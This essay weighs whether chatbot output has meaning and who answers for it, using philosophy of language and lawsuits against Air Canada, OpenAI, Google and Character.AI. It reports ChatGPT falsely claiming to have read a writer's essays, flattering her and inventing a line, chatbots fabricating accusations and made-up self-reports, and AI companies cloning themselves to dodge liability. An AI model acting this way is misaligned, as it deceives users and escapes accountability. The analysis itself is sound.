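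Stone and Stojnić imagine a human friend who plays the same game and gives the same description, but has the politician Paul Barras in mind and has misremembered the history. They say the text is still about Robespierre. This isn't obvious, because the friend may have said something false about Barras, just as Luke, the student who credited Peano with Gödel's proof, said something false about Peano rather than something true about Gödel. But Luke's "Peano" came with a history of use and "Marion Starlight" has none, so other people have only the description to go on. That description points to Robespierre even if GPT-4 never settled on anybody, as a chatbot playing twenty questions may never have settled on an object. The example is therefore weaker evidence of intentions than it first appears.

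### Convention without intention

Stone and Stojnić themselves reject the second claim, for people as well as machines. Suppose a quiz contestant means to say that cats belong to the family Felidae, but slips and says "Rats belong to the family Felidae". The answer is false and loses a point, although the contestant never intended to say anything about rats. In another example, a doctor points at Room 9 and tells a nurse, "She should receive her medication in two hours." The doctor is thinking of Mary, but Mary has swapped rooms with Jane, and the watch the doctor has just checked stopped an hour ago. The nurse gives Jane the medicine, at the wrong time for Mary, and can fairly claim to have followed the instructions.

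In psychologists' models of speech, the idea a speaker wants to express activates an entry in a mental dictionary, along with related entries, and the most active one is selected. This helps to explain slips such as "tennis bat" for "tennis racket", in which a related entry is selected instead. According to Stone and Stojnić, the word a person has used is the one whose entry was selected, and the entry's history determines which word that is. "Racket" in the tennis sense, for example, goes back through French to Arabic, while "racket" in the sense of noise began as an imitation of the sound. They argue that a language model also selects among items it has acquired from people's use of them. A wave that leaves letter-shaped marks on a beach selects nothing, so it hasn't produced words.

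When a speaker uses a word, it carries its conventional meaning. Stone and Stojnić compare a chatbot to a chess program, whose moves are moves in chess even though the program doesn't intend to follow the rules. Grindrod reaches a similar conclusion from older theories. The philosopher Gareth Evans held that a name's meaning depends partly on a community's practice of using it, and Ruth Millikan held that a linguistic item's meaning depends on the history of its reproduction. Grindrod suggests that communicative intentions may be one route to meaning, and that language models take another.

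Stone and Stojnić can even agree that Sita said something false about the window, because the entry she selected was the one for the animal. Their view is therefore closer to Hattiangadi and Schoubye's than the opposite conclusions suggest. Both pairs look for an internal state that leads to the word and distinguishes one "bat" from the other. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call this state an implicit intention and deny that models have it, while Stone and Stojnić call it the selection of a word and argue that models do it. The evidence about how models represent ambiguous words favours Stone and Stojnić on whether models have such a state.

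Stone and Stojnić's treatment of pronouns is more contentious. They think rules of language decide whom "she" refers to, whereas the usual view is that the speaker's intention does. They cite a sentence from the linguist Andrew Kehler: "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her." People hear this as a mistake, as if the speaker had called Reagan "her". If listeners were only trying to work out the most likely intention, they should have picked Thatcher, which would make perfect sense. The example shows that rules can override a sensible guess about intention, but not that intentions never matter. This matters less for chatbots, because the conversation so far usually makes clear whom a pronoun refers to, and "Madrid is the capital of Spain" has no pronouns.

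A sceptic could grant that "Madrid is the capital of Spain" is English and still deny that it is about Madrid. Following the philosopher Huw Price, Leighton (2025), in *Do LLMs Speak?*, separates two kinds of representation that sceptics who make this objection tend to conflate. The first is inferential, because the sentence supports "Madrid is in Spain" and rules out "Seville is the capital of Spain". The second is tracking the world, as a fuel gauge does by moving with the level of petrol. Language doesn't track things automatically, just as a map of Pittsburgh doesn't show a new street until somebody redraws it.

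On Leighton's minimal account, a sentence is about the world if people are entitled to treat it that way, within a practice where they may have to correct or withdraw it in light of evidence. Chatbots' sentences clearly represent in the inferential sense. They also represent in the second sense if such a practice is enough, but other theories require an intention or a causal link too. Leighton doesn't try to settle this, but the minimal account fits the Madrid sentence, since an atlas can confirm it and people would have to stop repeating it if Spain moved its capital. It also fits a note saying "It's raining" scribbled absent-mindedly. On Grice's analysis the writer meant nothing by it, but a passer-by can still treat it as information about the weather, and it would be wrong on a dry day.

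### What critics of a chatbot take for granted

In June 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg published screenshots of a conversation in which she asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. Stone and Stojnić use it as their main example. When she asked how it would know which essays were strongest, ChatGPT replied that it would read them as an editor or agent would. She sent a link to one, and it called the essay "a stunning piece". Later she noticed that its comments on another essay left out Madonna and Instagram, and she asked whether it was really reading them. It replied that it was reading every word, and praised a line she hadn't written, which called Instagram "a collective adolescent breakdown". ChatGPT then apologised and said it had been unable to open that essay, but its reply still implied that it had read others, which Stone and Stojnić say it hadn't.

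The obvious criticisms of ChatGPT's answers here, that they were false, flattering and fabricated, all assume that the answers meant something. "I am actually reading them" can be false only if it means that ChatGPT is reading the essays. Calling the answers flattering assumes that "stunning" is praise. Researchers who measure sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, likewise have to compare the content of its answers with what users already believe. The line about Instagram would have been harmless in a short story, but it was a fabrication here because ChatGPT's sentence attributed it to Guinzburg.

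Critics who deny that the words have meaning can say that ChatGPT produced text which readers tend to interpret as false claims, rather than that it made false claims. Hattiangadi and Schoubye similarly describe hallucinations, the false statements that chatbots make up, as sentences that are false "on their most natural interpretation". So the exchange doesn't prove that chatbots' words have meaning. But this wording is cumbersome and adds nothing to the criticism. It could also give a company the bad excuse that its chatbot's words can't be false because they mean nothing.

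One can accept that the words have meaning without approving of them. Stone and Stojnić call meaning a low bar, and think that even true sentences can be manipulative. ChatGPT offered to draft part of Guinzburg's letter, though she hadn't asked it to. The offer may have contained nothing false, but Stone and Stojnić see it as a way of keeping her on the site. They add that extravagant praise would be a bad feature even in a system that had read her essays and admired them.

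### Poems, nursery rhymes and ruins

Literary critics were arguing about words without an author long before chatbots existed. In 1982 Steven Knapp and Walter Benn Michaels claimed that a text's meaning is the same thing as what its author meant. They imagined someone walking on a beach who finds a stanza by Wordsworth in the sand, then sees a wave wash up and leave the next stanza beneath it. If she decides that the sea made the marks by accident, they argued, she should conclude that the marks only resemble words. If scientists then emerged from a submarine, cheering because their experiment had worked, she could treat the marks as language again, since they would have an author.

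Unlike the wave, a chatbot has human writing behind it. The philosophical essay *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* compares the beach poem to an exact copy of a language model that forms by accident, with no human writing behind it. The essay argues that the copy's sentences would be neither true nor false, but that ChatGPT's can be true or false because people wrote its training text and its designers built it to give true answers. Nobody has to intend each sentence. For example, when a bank's computer sends a message for "Samuel" to an email address shared by a father and son of that name, the message refers to one of them in particular, though nobody at the bank was thinking of either.

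The designers' purpose can't be all that matters, given Lederman and Mahowald's example of two teams who build the same model for different uses. The history of the words seems more important. The beach poem suggests that marks need some history connecting them with people who use language, but a chatbot's sentence has such a history. Needing that history also doesn't imply that somebody intended the particular sentence.

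In *Mapping the Latent Spaces of Culture*, Underwood questions whether meaning depends on authors. Historians often find meaning in things that never had a single author with a clear purpose, such as genres, nursery rhymes, folktale motifs and ruins. He sees language models as models of culture, not of an individual mind. His example is CLIP, a network that matches text with images. Artists who used it to guide image generators found that adding "Unreal Engine" to a prompt gave the pictures a cartoon-like style. Unreal Engine is software for making video games, and many captions of game screenshots mention it. The phrase came to stand for that style because of these captions, not because of the dictionary meaning of "unreal" or because anyone decided it should.

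A community's shared patterns can carry a meaning that no individual intended, but this isn't always the kind of meaning that makes a sentence true or false. A historian can learn about the local economy from a ruined mill, much as a doctor can learn from spots that a patient has measles, but neither the mill nor the spots are true or false. Underwood's argument is a good answer to the claim that models' output has no meaning of any kind, but it doesn't settle whether the sentence about Madrid is true. He also thinks that calling models devoid of meaning distracts critics from what the models do well and how people might misuse them. He fears, for example, that deepfakes could create closed subcultures whose beliefs are hard to challenge.

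Perez Leon (2024), in *Do Language Models Communicate?*, draws on the philosopher Jacques Derrida, who argued that writing must remain readable when its author is absent or dead, so its meaning can't depend on the author's intention. Perez Leon argues that people often communicate when intent is absent or unreliable, so communication can't require it. The quiz answer and the doctor's instruction support this. Perez Leon goes further and defines understanding as arriving at the best interpretation, which allows language models to communicate and understand. But without some condition on where the marks came from, this definition would also cover someone who reads a sentence in an ant's trail.

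### What a missing intention changes

If chatbots have no communicative intentions, their sentences can still have their ordinary English meanings and be true or false. They would lack only the meaning that depends on the speaker. Suppose a tenant asks her letting agent whether the engineer is coming today, and the agent replies, "He has a job in Leeds." The words mean only that the engineer has work there. The agent also implies that he isn't coming, by intending her to work that out. A chatbot without intentions would imply nothing by the same words. The tenant would probably draw the same conclusion, and she might be right to, since people usually give this answer when the engineer isn't coming.

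The 2021 passage is most plausible in such cases. Bender and colleagues write there that a reader's comprehension of "the implicit meaning" is an illusion. If there is no speaker, the tenant is wrong to think that somebody is hinting at something, but she is still right that the sentence means the engineer has a job in Leeds.

If ChatGPT had no intention, its claims to have read Guinzburg's essays were false but not lies, because lying requires an intention to mislead. When a person's answer is ambiguous, the listener can ask which meaning the person intended. But if a chatbot intended neither meaning, and the conversation doesn't settle what its answer meant, asking can only produce a new and clearer sentence.

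The absence of an intention also affects how people can learn from a chatbot. Hattiangadi and Schoubye point out that if chatbots assert nothing, their users can't gain knowledge from testimony, and they leave open how users gain it instead. One possible answer is that users rely on a chatbot as they rely on a thermometer, because it is usually accurate and without supposing that it is sincere. A user who believes Claude about Madrid would then need evidence that Claude usually gets such questions right.

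## Who is responsible for what a model says

Readers usually assume that somebody wrote a sentence and would stand by it if challenged. Bender and colleagues based their 2021 account of harm on this assumption. They write that people take text in their own language to express the intent of individuals "who have accountability for what is said". A language model's text looks the same, but perhaps nobody has checked it or will answer for it.

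Suppose a letting agent writes to a tenant that an engineer will visit on Tuesday. The tenant can reasonably take the day off work, because the agent has presumably checked the diary and will have to explain if nobody comes. If a chatbot writes the same sentence, the tenant may still assume that someone has checked and that there is somebody to complain to. She could then lose a day's pay because nobody had checked.

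Bender and colleagues give more serious examples. Extremists could fill a message board with generated posts, so that a newcomer would think many people shared the views there. In 2017, translation software mistranslated a Palestinian man's Facebook post, "good morning", as "attack them" in Hebrew, and Israeli police arrested him. The police attributed the software's words to him, which shows that readers can project the wrong intention onto a text even when a real person wrote the original. Other harms in the paper don't depend on readers projecting an intention. A slur can hurt a reader who knows that a machine produced it, and a model that outputs somebody's home address puts that person at risk.

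The argument moves quickly from missing intent to missing accountability, although one can occur without the other, as with the railway announcement. Bender and colleagues allow for this in their footnote, which includes the organisation that deploys a system. In their summary they say only that synthetic text *can* enter a conversation with nobody accountable for it. If the harm comes from this lack of accountability, a court or a company can remove much of it without changing the model.

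### The ELIZA effect and chatbot confessions

In 1966 the MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum described ELIZA, a program whose best-known script imitated a psychotherapist. It looked for keywords and filled in stock replies, so a sentence about the user's mother might get the answer "Tell me more about your family." Weizenbaum later recalled that his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it alone. The "ELIZA effect" is people's habit of projecting feelings, intent and responsibility onto a machine, even when they know it is one. Telling users that they are talking to a machine may therefore not be enough to prevent this.

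Modern chatbots produce the effect much more easily. Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming surveyed 300 Americans for a paper published in 2024, and about two thirds thought ChatGPT might have some degree of conscious experience. But consciousness isn't the same as intent, and people can tick a box in a survey without much conviction, so what they do with chatbots is better evidence.

People sometimes ask a chatbot to explain what went wrong. *A New Year's Resolution for Everyone* (Williams and Tobin-Miyaji, 2026), a post for the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American campaign group, discusses two examples. When the social network X briefly suspended the account of its own chatbot, Grok, users asked Grok why, and it gave them different explanations. X's owner, Elon Musk, then wrote that the suspension was an error and that Grok didn't know the reason. In the second example,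 a mother asked ChatGPT to "self-report what went wrong" after her son's conversations with it had become manic and delusional. ChatGPT replied at length that it had failed him by encouraging his delusions.

Williams and Tobin-Miyaji argue that a chatbot asked to explain a failure produces text that resembles an error report, and cannot reflect on what it did. They are right about Grok, because the decision to suspend the account happened outside the model and its parameters could not have recorded it. But their claim is too strong in general, since Lindsey's experiments suggest that some models can tell, unreliably, whether they were inclined to say a particular word. Knowing why a series of conversations harmed somebody would require much more. ChatGPT's account of the son's case may still have been accurate, since anyone could have reached the same conclusion by reading the transcript.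 It would then be a reader's analysis written in the first person, and the mother would have no more reason to trust it than any other reader's.

They also worry that talk of chatbots deciding and admitting things draws attention away from the companies that built them. Such talk can also draw attention to those companies. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, is suing Google over false claims that its chatbots made about him, including accusations of rape. According to the Delaware Superior Court's *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), he alleges that Google's AI admitted to a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike, and to having given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users. Google objected that Starbuck wanted the court to believe the AI on these points while he also argued that it constantly made things up.

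Judge Meghan Adams let both admissions stand for the time being. At that stage of a case, a Delaware judge has to accept allegations that could be true, and she would not rule out that the AI could examine its own design and report it correctly. Her ruling applied that procedural standard and did not decide whether a chatbot can do this. A language model ordinarily has no access to records of its conversations with other users, so the figure is probably made up, however precise it looks. Google's records should show whether it is.

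### The accountability argument

Geurts and other commitment theorists make assertion itself depend on accountability. Applied to language models, their view gives a short argument:

1. To assert something is to become answerable for it.
2. A language model cannot be answerable for anything.
3. A language model therefore asserts nothing.

The argument is attractive because it needs no theory of what goes on inside a model. It implies that even a model with clear communicative intentions would assert nothing if it could not answer for its words.

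Spokespersons complicate the argument that a model can't assert anything because it can't answer for what it says. A spokesperson's scripted statement is plainly an assertion, even though the employer answers for it. Similarly, if a landlord's company uses a chatbot that writes "An engineer will visit on Tuesday", the sentence might still be an assertion by the company, even if the chatbot can't answer for it. The argument shows at most that the model asserts nothing on its own behalf.

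Corporations are a problem for the view that only a conscious being can be answerable. A company has no feelings, but it can publish a correction, lose a lawsuit and go bankrupt. A defender of the view can reply that a company acts through people, and that penalties work because those people have salaries and reputations to lose. This seems right about how companies behave, but it implies that whether a model is answerable depends on the arrangements people have made around it.

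The opposite mistake is to infer that someone has made an assertion whenever someone is liable. If a faulty fuel gauge reads half full and leaves a driver stranded, the manufacturer may have to pay, but nobody would conclude that the manufacturer told the driver the tank was half full.

A chatbot resembles the gauge in some ways and the spokesperson in others. Unlike a gauge, it can give reasons when a user challenges it and withdraw what it said, as ChatGPT did when it apologised to Guinzburg about her essays. But apologising had no consequences for the model, which could have made the same false claim to another writer a minute later. The developer can retrain a model that keeps making a mistake, but this is closer to repairing a gauge than to holding somebody to account. Today's chatbots thus produce the responses expected of someone who is challenged, but any penalty falls on someone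 else.

Another reply to the second premise is that answerability is a status a society can grant to whatever it likes. A company, for example, can owe money from the day its founders register it. Officials in Delaware, the legal home of more than two thirds of the Fortune 500, have proposed something similar for AI. Their draft law would let an AI agent be the legally recognised manager of a new kind of business, the Artificial Intelligence Company. Stan (2026) reports in *Delaware AIC* that such a company, supervised by state regulators, could sign contracts, own property and face lawsuits. Quinn (2026) reports in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* that nobody had introduced the bill in the state's legislature by mid-November.

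Legal status alone would not be enough. *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law* (Markovic, 2026) describes the work of two researchers who warn that such a company could escape accountability by cloning itself. Software might, in effect, leave a debt with one copy and carry on as another, which a person can't do. Regulators could require each company to hold enough money to pay its likely debts, so that penalties could be collected. The loss might still matter to the software only if it interfered with the software's goals.

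The reply shows that the second premise is a fact about current institutions, which a legislature could change. It also shows that the argument can't support the 2021 paper's claim that a model lacks communicative intent. Suppose Delaware passed its law at midnight, and the same model sent a customer the same sentence just before and just after. If only the later sentence is an assertion, then we can't infer anything about what a model is like from whether it asserts things.

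### When a chatbot's answer is false

Courts have to decide who is liable for what a model says even while philosophers disagree about whether it has communicative intent. When Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It answered that a passenger could claim the reduction up to 90 days after the airline issued the ticket. The answer linked to another page of the website, which ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets at full price, and the airline later refused to refund the difference. The Civil Resolution Tribunal's decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) records the airline's argument that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot.

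Christopher Rivers, who decided the case for the tribunal in British Columbia, took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He called that argument "a remarkable submission". He found that the chatbot was part of the website, and that Moffatt had no reason to know that one part was accurate and another was not. He ordered Air Canada to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including 650.88 in damages. The small-claims ruling does not bind other courts. Moffatt won without having to prove anybody's intention, by showing that the airline had been careless about a misleading statement and that a customer had reasonably relied on it and lost money.

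OpenAI won a Georgia case in which the reader had not relied on ChatGPT's answer. In May 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. ChatGPT falsely told him that Mark Walters, a radio host, had been accused of embezzling the group's money. Walters sued OpenAI over the claim. Riehl had established within about an hour and a half that it was untrue, and ABA Journal, the American Bar Association's magazine, reports that he never published it.

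OpenAI argued that ChatGPT is a tool and not a publisher, according to Law360's *OpenAI Must Face Defamation Suit From Ga. Radio Host*. OpenAI also pointed to its terms of use, under which users "take ultimate responsibility" for what they publish. In a filing reproduced on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, Walters's lawyers compared the company to a gossip who starts a rumour with "Now this may not be true, but".

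Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 on three independent grounds (Tedone, 2026). She found that a reader in Riehl's position, who knew that ChatGPT made things up and had seen its warnings, could not have taken its answer as stating facts about Walters. She also found that Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault, and that he had admitted he suffered no damage. Cason rejected his argument that releasing a chatbot known to make mistakes was negligent, because that standard would make a developer liable for every error, no matter how careful the developer had been.

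In *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, the law professor Eric Goldman says that the case was too weak to settle much, but that if warnings always defeat a claim, this kind of lawsuit has no future. That would be a poor result, because a warning that covers every answer doesn't help users spot the false ones. Cason's reasoning also depended heavily on Riehl's scepticism, so it would not obviously apply to an employer who asked a chatbot about a job applicant and believed the answer.

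Google relied on the Georgia ruling when it asked the Delaware court to dismiss Starbuck's case, but Adams refused on July 24, 2026. Cason had ruled after both sides gathered evidence, whereas nobody had yet shown the Delaware court which warnings Google's users saw. Delaware law also doesn't require proof that a reader believed the statement. Adams did not decide whether an AI's output can be defamatory, because Google had accepted for its motion that it can. Both sides can now gather evidence, and Starbuck has yet to prove any of his allegations. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that he dropped a similar case against Meta.

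Intention matters more in Starbuck's case than in Moffatt's. Both sides treat him as a public figure, so he must prove what American law calls actual malice, meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. When the defendant is an organisation, he must show that the particular people responsible for the publication had this state of mind. Starbuck says he wrote to Google's legal department twice in the summer of 2025, before the 22 statements he is suing over appeared, and that Google did nothing. The court therefore has to find out which people at Google could have stopped the statements, what they knew and when, but not what the chatbot meant.

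### Whether chatbot output counts as speech

Megan Garcia's lawsuit raised the question of the missing speaker more directly. Her 14-year-old son killed himself after conversations with a Character.AI chatbot that played a *Game of Thrones* character. She sued the company behind it, Character Technologies, along with its founders and Google, for wrongful death, negligence and product liability. The company replied that the US First Amendment's protection of free speech barred her claims. It compared them to earlier lawsuits that blamed suicides on an Ozzy Osbourne song and the game Dungeons & Dragons.

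But people wrote the song and the game. Garcia's lawyers argued that a chatbot's output is not speech unless it reflects a human intention to communicate a message. The National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case* explains that they cited an appeal court's decision about Blackie, a talking cat whose owners had challenged a city's requirement that they buy a business licence. The judges doubted that a cat had free-speech rights and said that even if Blackie did, his owners need not assert them because "Blackie can clearly speak for himself". Character Technologies called the comparison misplaced.

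In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the lawsuit to continue. She wrote that she was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage", and that the company had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM" should count as speech. That last phrase, quoted by Courthouse News, closely resembles "stitching together" in the 2021 passage. However, the Free Speech Center at Middle Tennessee State University reports that she also let the company rely on its users' right to receive the chatbot's "speech". The parties have since settled, so this remains a provisional ruling by a single trial judge.

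FIRE, a free-speech group, objected in a brief that Conway had broken with a long tradition of extending the First Amendment to new media. Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, argues that without this protection the government could decide which answers an AI may give. This worry is serious, because a law that forbade chatbots to criticise the president would harm readers whether or not any chatbot intended its criticism. But that harm is a reason to protect what people may read, and doesn't establish that a chatbot or its developer was expressing anything.

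The dispute has reopened in another Florida case, in which a widow says that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the 2025 shooting at Florida State University in which her husband died. In September 2026 OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss her lawsuit, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The next month she told the court that the First Amendment does not shield the company, as Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports.

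### "No one meant it" as an attack and an excuse

The absence of a speaker thus helps different sides in different cases. Garcia used it to argue against constitutional protection for a company. Air Canada and OpenAI made related arguments in their own defence: Air Canada distanced itself from its chatbot, and OpenAI called its chatbot a mere tool. Garcia's lawyers complained that the defendants "cannot have it both ways", and it does seem too convenient for a company to treat an answer as speech when the government wants to restrict it and as nobody's statement when it hurts someone.

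The two positions are less contradictory than they look, because the legal questions need different things.

| Legal question | What decides it | Whose state of mind matters |
|---|---|---|
| Did a company carelessly mislead a customer? | The care it took, and whether the customer reasonably relied on the answer | Nobody's intention |
| Did it defame a private person? | Whether it was at least negligent, among other things | Nobody's intention |
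| Did it defame a public figure? | Whether it knew the statement was false or was reckless about it | The responsible people's |
| Is the output protected speech? | Unsettled | The speaker's, if protection depends on a speaker; otherwise nobody's |

A newspaper has First Amendment protection and can still lose a defamation case. A court could similarly protect chatbot output for the sake of readers and still hold a company liable for a careless falsehood. The fact that no one meant the statement is a poor defense to negligence, which doesn't require intent. If readers' rights are enough to justify free-speech protection, the lack of intent is also a weaker argument against that protection than Garcia's lawyers suggested. It matters most where the law requires a guilty state of mind, and in those cases a court should look beyond the model and examine the company's staff.

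Legislators could avoid the question by treating chatbots as products. EPIC has drafted a bill that does this, and Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* describes the AI LEAD Act, proposed by Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, which would let victims sue developers under product liability law. Product liability suits a case where a chatbot encourages a teenager's despair, because a jury can ask whether a safer design was available. It fits less well when the complaint is about an idea in the text. If a court called an unwelcome political opinion a defect, it would bring back the problem that worries Barthold.

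### Published rules and the company's intentions

A company that publishes rules for its model might seem to supply the missing intention. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude are long public documents on how the companies want their models to behave. Whether such rules make the company the one who means a sentence depends on how closely they determine what the model says.

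Suppose the landlord's company instructs its chatbot to tell anyone who smells gas to leave the building and ring the emergency number. The company intends tenants who smell gas to receive exactly this message and to act on it because they recognise it as an instruction. When the chatbot gives them the message, the company is communicating through it, much as it would through a printed notice. A rule that the chatbot must be accurate about repairs is different, because it expresses only a general intention and no particular message. If the chatbot promises a visit when no engineer is coming, it has broken the rule, and the company can hardly have intended that falsehood.

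Developers' published rules mostly set standards of the second sort and leave the wording to the model, so they rarely make the company the author of a particular answer. This agrees with the 2021 footnote on steering. But disowning the words does not remove responsibility for them. An employer who gives staff a handbook doesn't mean everything they say to customers, but may still have to pay when they mislead a customer.

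The rules could matter more as evidence. Walters lost on negligence partly because he offered no evidence of what precautions a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have taken. A future claimant could point to precautions that a developer had publicly promised and then neglected. In a case like Starbuck's, a rule against inventing accusations would make it harder to believe that a company had built its model to defame people. But it would count against the company if staff learnt that the model was breaking the rule and left the model running. A jury could then find that the staff were reckless about whether Starbuck was a criminal, even though they had not meant to tell anyone that he was.

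## Whether calling models parrots helps or hinders reducing harm

Bender and Gebru introduced the phrase "stochastic parrots" in a paper about harm, and many people who still use it hope to prevent harm. Whether the phrase helps them do so is a separate question from whether it is true. A false claim can keep people safe, as when parents tell children that every mushroom in the wood is poisonous, and an accurate description of a machine could make people careless about it. People also confuse the dispute by using the phrase for two different claims. Bender and Gebru mean that nobody intends anything by a model's text, but in popular use the phrase often means that models are useless.

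### The case for plain description

The case for the phrase is part of a wider objection to describing machines in human terms. In *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, Bender and Inie (2026) criticise words that credit a program with thinking, such as "reasoning", or with communicating, such as "told" and "lied". They also criticise sentences that make the program the actor. "ChatGPT helps the students", for example, leaves out both the company that built ChatGPT and the school that chose to use it. They would rather people said who is using a system and what for.

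Suppose a landlord writes to a tenant, "Our AI decided not to renew your lease." The tenant can hardly argue with that. If the letter said, "We bought a program that ranks tenants by risk, and we are not renewing the riskiest tenth," she would know whom to challenge and could ask what the program counts as a risk.

Bender and Inie expect plain language to reduce misplaced trust as well as keep companies accountable. They cite research in which people associated more competence with the term "artificial intelligence" than with names such as "decision support systems". In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott had already complained that a researcher who calls the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND" has assumed what he needs to show. McDermott suggested calling it "G0034" and seeing whether anyone still thought it had something to do with understanding.

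*Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni, 2026) argues that companies also use familiar words in a narrow technical sense while benefiting from what those words suggest to everyone else. It coins the term "glosslighting" for this, from "glossary" and "gaslight". Google, for example, describes AI agents as showing "reasoning, planning, and memory" and some autonomy. If a critic objects that programs have no autonomy, an engineer can answer that an agent is only a loop that generates text, runs tools and repeats until some condition is met. LaCroix and colleagues find the same pattern in a well-known paper on "chain of thought", the practice of having a model write out intermediate steps. The text of that paper leaves open whether the model is really reasoning, but the title says that the method "elicits reasoning".

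LaCroix and colleagues think nobody has to intend the deception, as long as the misunderstanding is foreseeable and funders, journalists and investors reward it. They also cite *The AI Con* (2025), a book by Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, to argue that hype benefits researchers with departments to fund as well as businesses with products to sell.

"Stochastic parrot" has the advantage of having no flattering everyday sense for a company to exploit. But it does have two meanings. The narrow one describes how a model produces text, while the everyday one implies that the model, like a parrot, has nothing to contribute. Someone can use the phrase to suggest that models can't do much and then, when a model proves a theorem, reply that it only ever described how models produce text. This fits the definition of glosslighting quite well, whether or not the speaker means to mislead.

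Bender has sometimes encouraged the wider reading. In the 2025 interview, she said that when a model's output is true or useful, "that's by chance". This is a much stronger claim than that nobody meant the output. A model gives "Canberra" a higher probability than "Sydney" because most people who write about Australia's capital get it right, so its correct answer is not a matter of luck. She also spoke warmly of "ridicule as praxis", Hanna's idea that showing what is funny about something can be an effective way to fight it. Ridicule depends on the everyday meaning of "parrot". But Bender has also written that some narrowly defined uses of machine learning, such as spell-checkers, are worthwhile, so she does not hold that everything sold as AI is useless.

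### Harms from models that work

Gyges accepts most of the 2021 paper's concerns about bias, energy and concentrated power, but thinks the parrot argument makes them harder to address. Students can hand in essays they didn't write because models write passable essays. The Chinese government uses models trained in minority languages to watch and control ethnic minorities at home and abroad. Anyone deciding whether to worry about an American agency doing the same has to judge whether the technology is capable of it, and people who have been told that it isn't will see no need for a law against such use.

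Gyges describes two ways the argument does damage. Readers who have successfully used a chatbot stop trusting the critic, even where the critic is right. Readers who believe the critic conclude that chatbots are a fad they can wait out. Underwood has a similar worry, that calling models meaningless distracts people from what models do well.

Kempt and Lavie (2026), in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, think the parrot label suited early language models but not those that work through a problem step by step. They point out that a machine's speech can be fundamentally different from a person's without being worse. They also think the label may lead people who know little about the technology to underestimate it, leaving them more exposed to its risks, and that the image of a parrot "might dampen the demand for regulation". They offer no evidence for this guess. The label could also increase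 that demand, because people who see models as parrots might want stricter rules before hospitals let a model take charge of prescriptions.

Many harms come from models that fail, particularly when the failures are hard to spot. Israeli police arrested a man over Facebook's mistranslation of "good morning". Part of the problem was that the wrong translation read so well, and Gebru told the journalist Julia Angwin that there were no cues that anything had gone wrong. Surveillance also does harm when it works, though to different people.

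Jobs are a mixed case too. If a manager wrongly believes that a chatbot can do the work of the complaints department, the staff still lose their jobs. In *The AI Boom Is a Corporate Project. It Can Be Disrupted*, the organiser Kelly Hayes opens an interview with the technology journalist Brian Merchant by asking what happens when a technology can remake the world without working particularly well. The question is a good reply to anyone who thinks that only capable systems can be dangerous, but it doesn't fully answer Gyges, because the remedy depends on whether the system works. If the chatbot handles complaints badly, the company has a reason to rehire people once customers start leaving. If it handles them well, the jobs won't come back, and the staff need retraining, compensation or a union contract that anticipated this. Someone who is sure that models don't work will prepare only for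 the case where the chatbot fails.

### The charge against the left

In early 2026, the journalist Dan Kagan-Kans made a similar criticism of the political left. In his Transformer article *The left is missing out on AI*, he argues that left-wing writers have convinced themselves that models only guess the next word, and so treat questions about what AI can do as settled. He quotes versions of this claim from *The Nation*, *The New Republic*, *The New York Review of Books* and *n+1*, and from the science fiction writer Cory Doctorow, who calls AI "a spicy autocomplete machine". Kagan-Kans traces the idea to Bender. He says her claim about meaning was a philosophical one about what training on text can achieve in principle, and that people who picked it up third-hand mistook it for a description of what models can do.

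Kagan-Kans compares the result to an old argument about climate change, that carbon dioxide is too scarce to matter because it makes up only 0.04% of the atmosphere. That argument ignores how carbon dioxide absorbs heat, just as "it only predicts the next word" ignores what predicting the next word takes. Both use a description of the mechanism in place of evidence about the effects. He also quotes a forecast from *n+1* in autumn 2025 that progress in AI, already slowing, would stall. A year later models were proving conjectures that had been open for decades, so anyone who had planned around that forecast would have been badly prepared.

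Kagan-Kans is less persuasive about jobs. Doctorow and others say employers are replacing good workers with bad software, and Bender and Hanna write that AI won't replace people's jobs but will make those jobs worse. Kagan-Kans finds it baffling that critics fear bosses who try to fill jobs with something that can't do the work. But managers do make mistakes that harm other people, so the critics' view is consistent, even if it turns out to be wrong.

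His quotations show that the "autocomplete" view is common in several magazines, but not how much of it comes from the parrot paper. Matt Bruenig, a left-wing policy writer who rejects the view, explained it to him differently, saying that the technology industry had lost its credibility by spending the previous decade promoting cryptocurrencies, which Bruenig considers useless for production. People who dislike the companies may also like to believe that the product is worthless, and would have found some phrase for that belief even without the paper.

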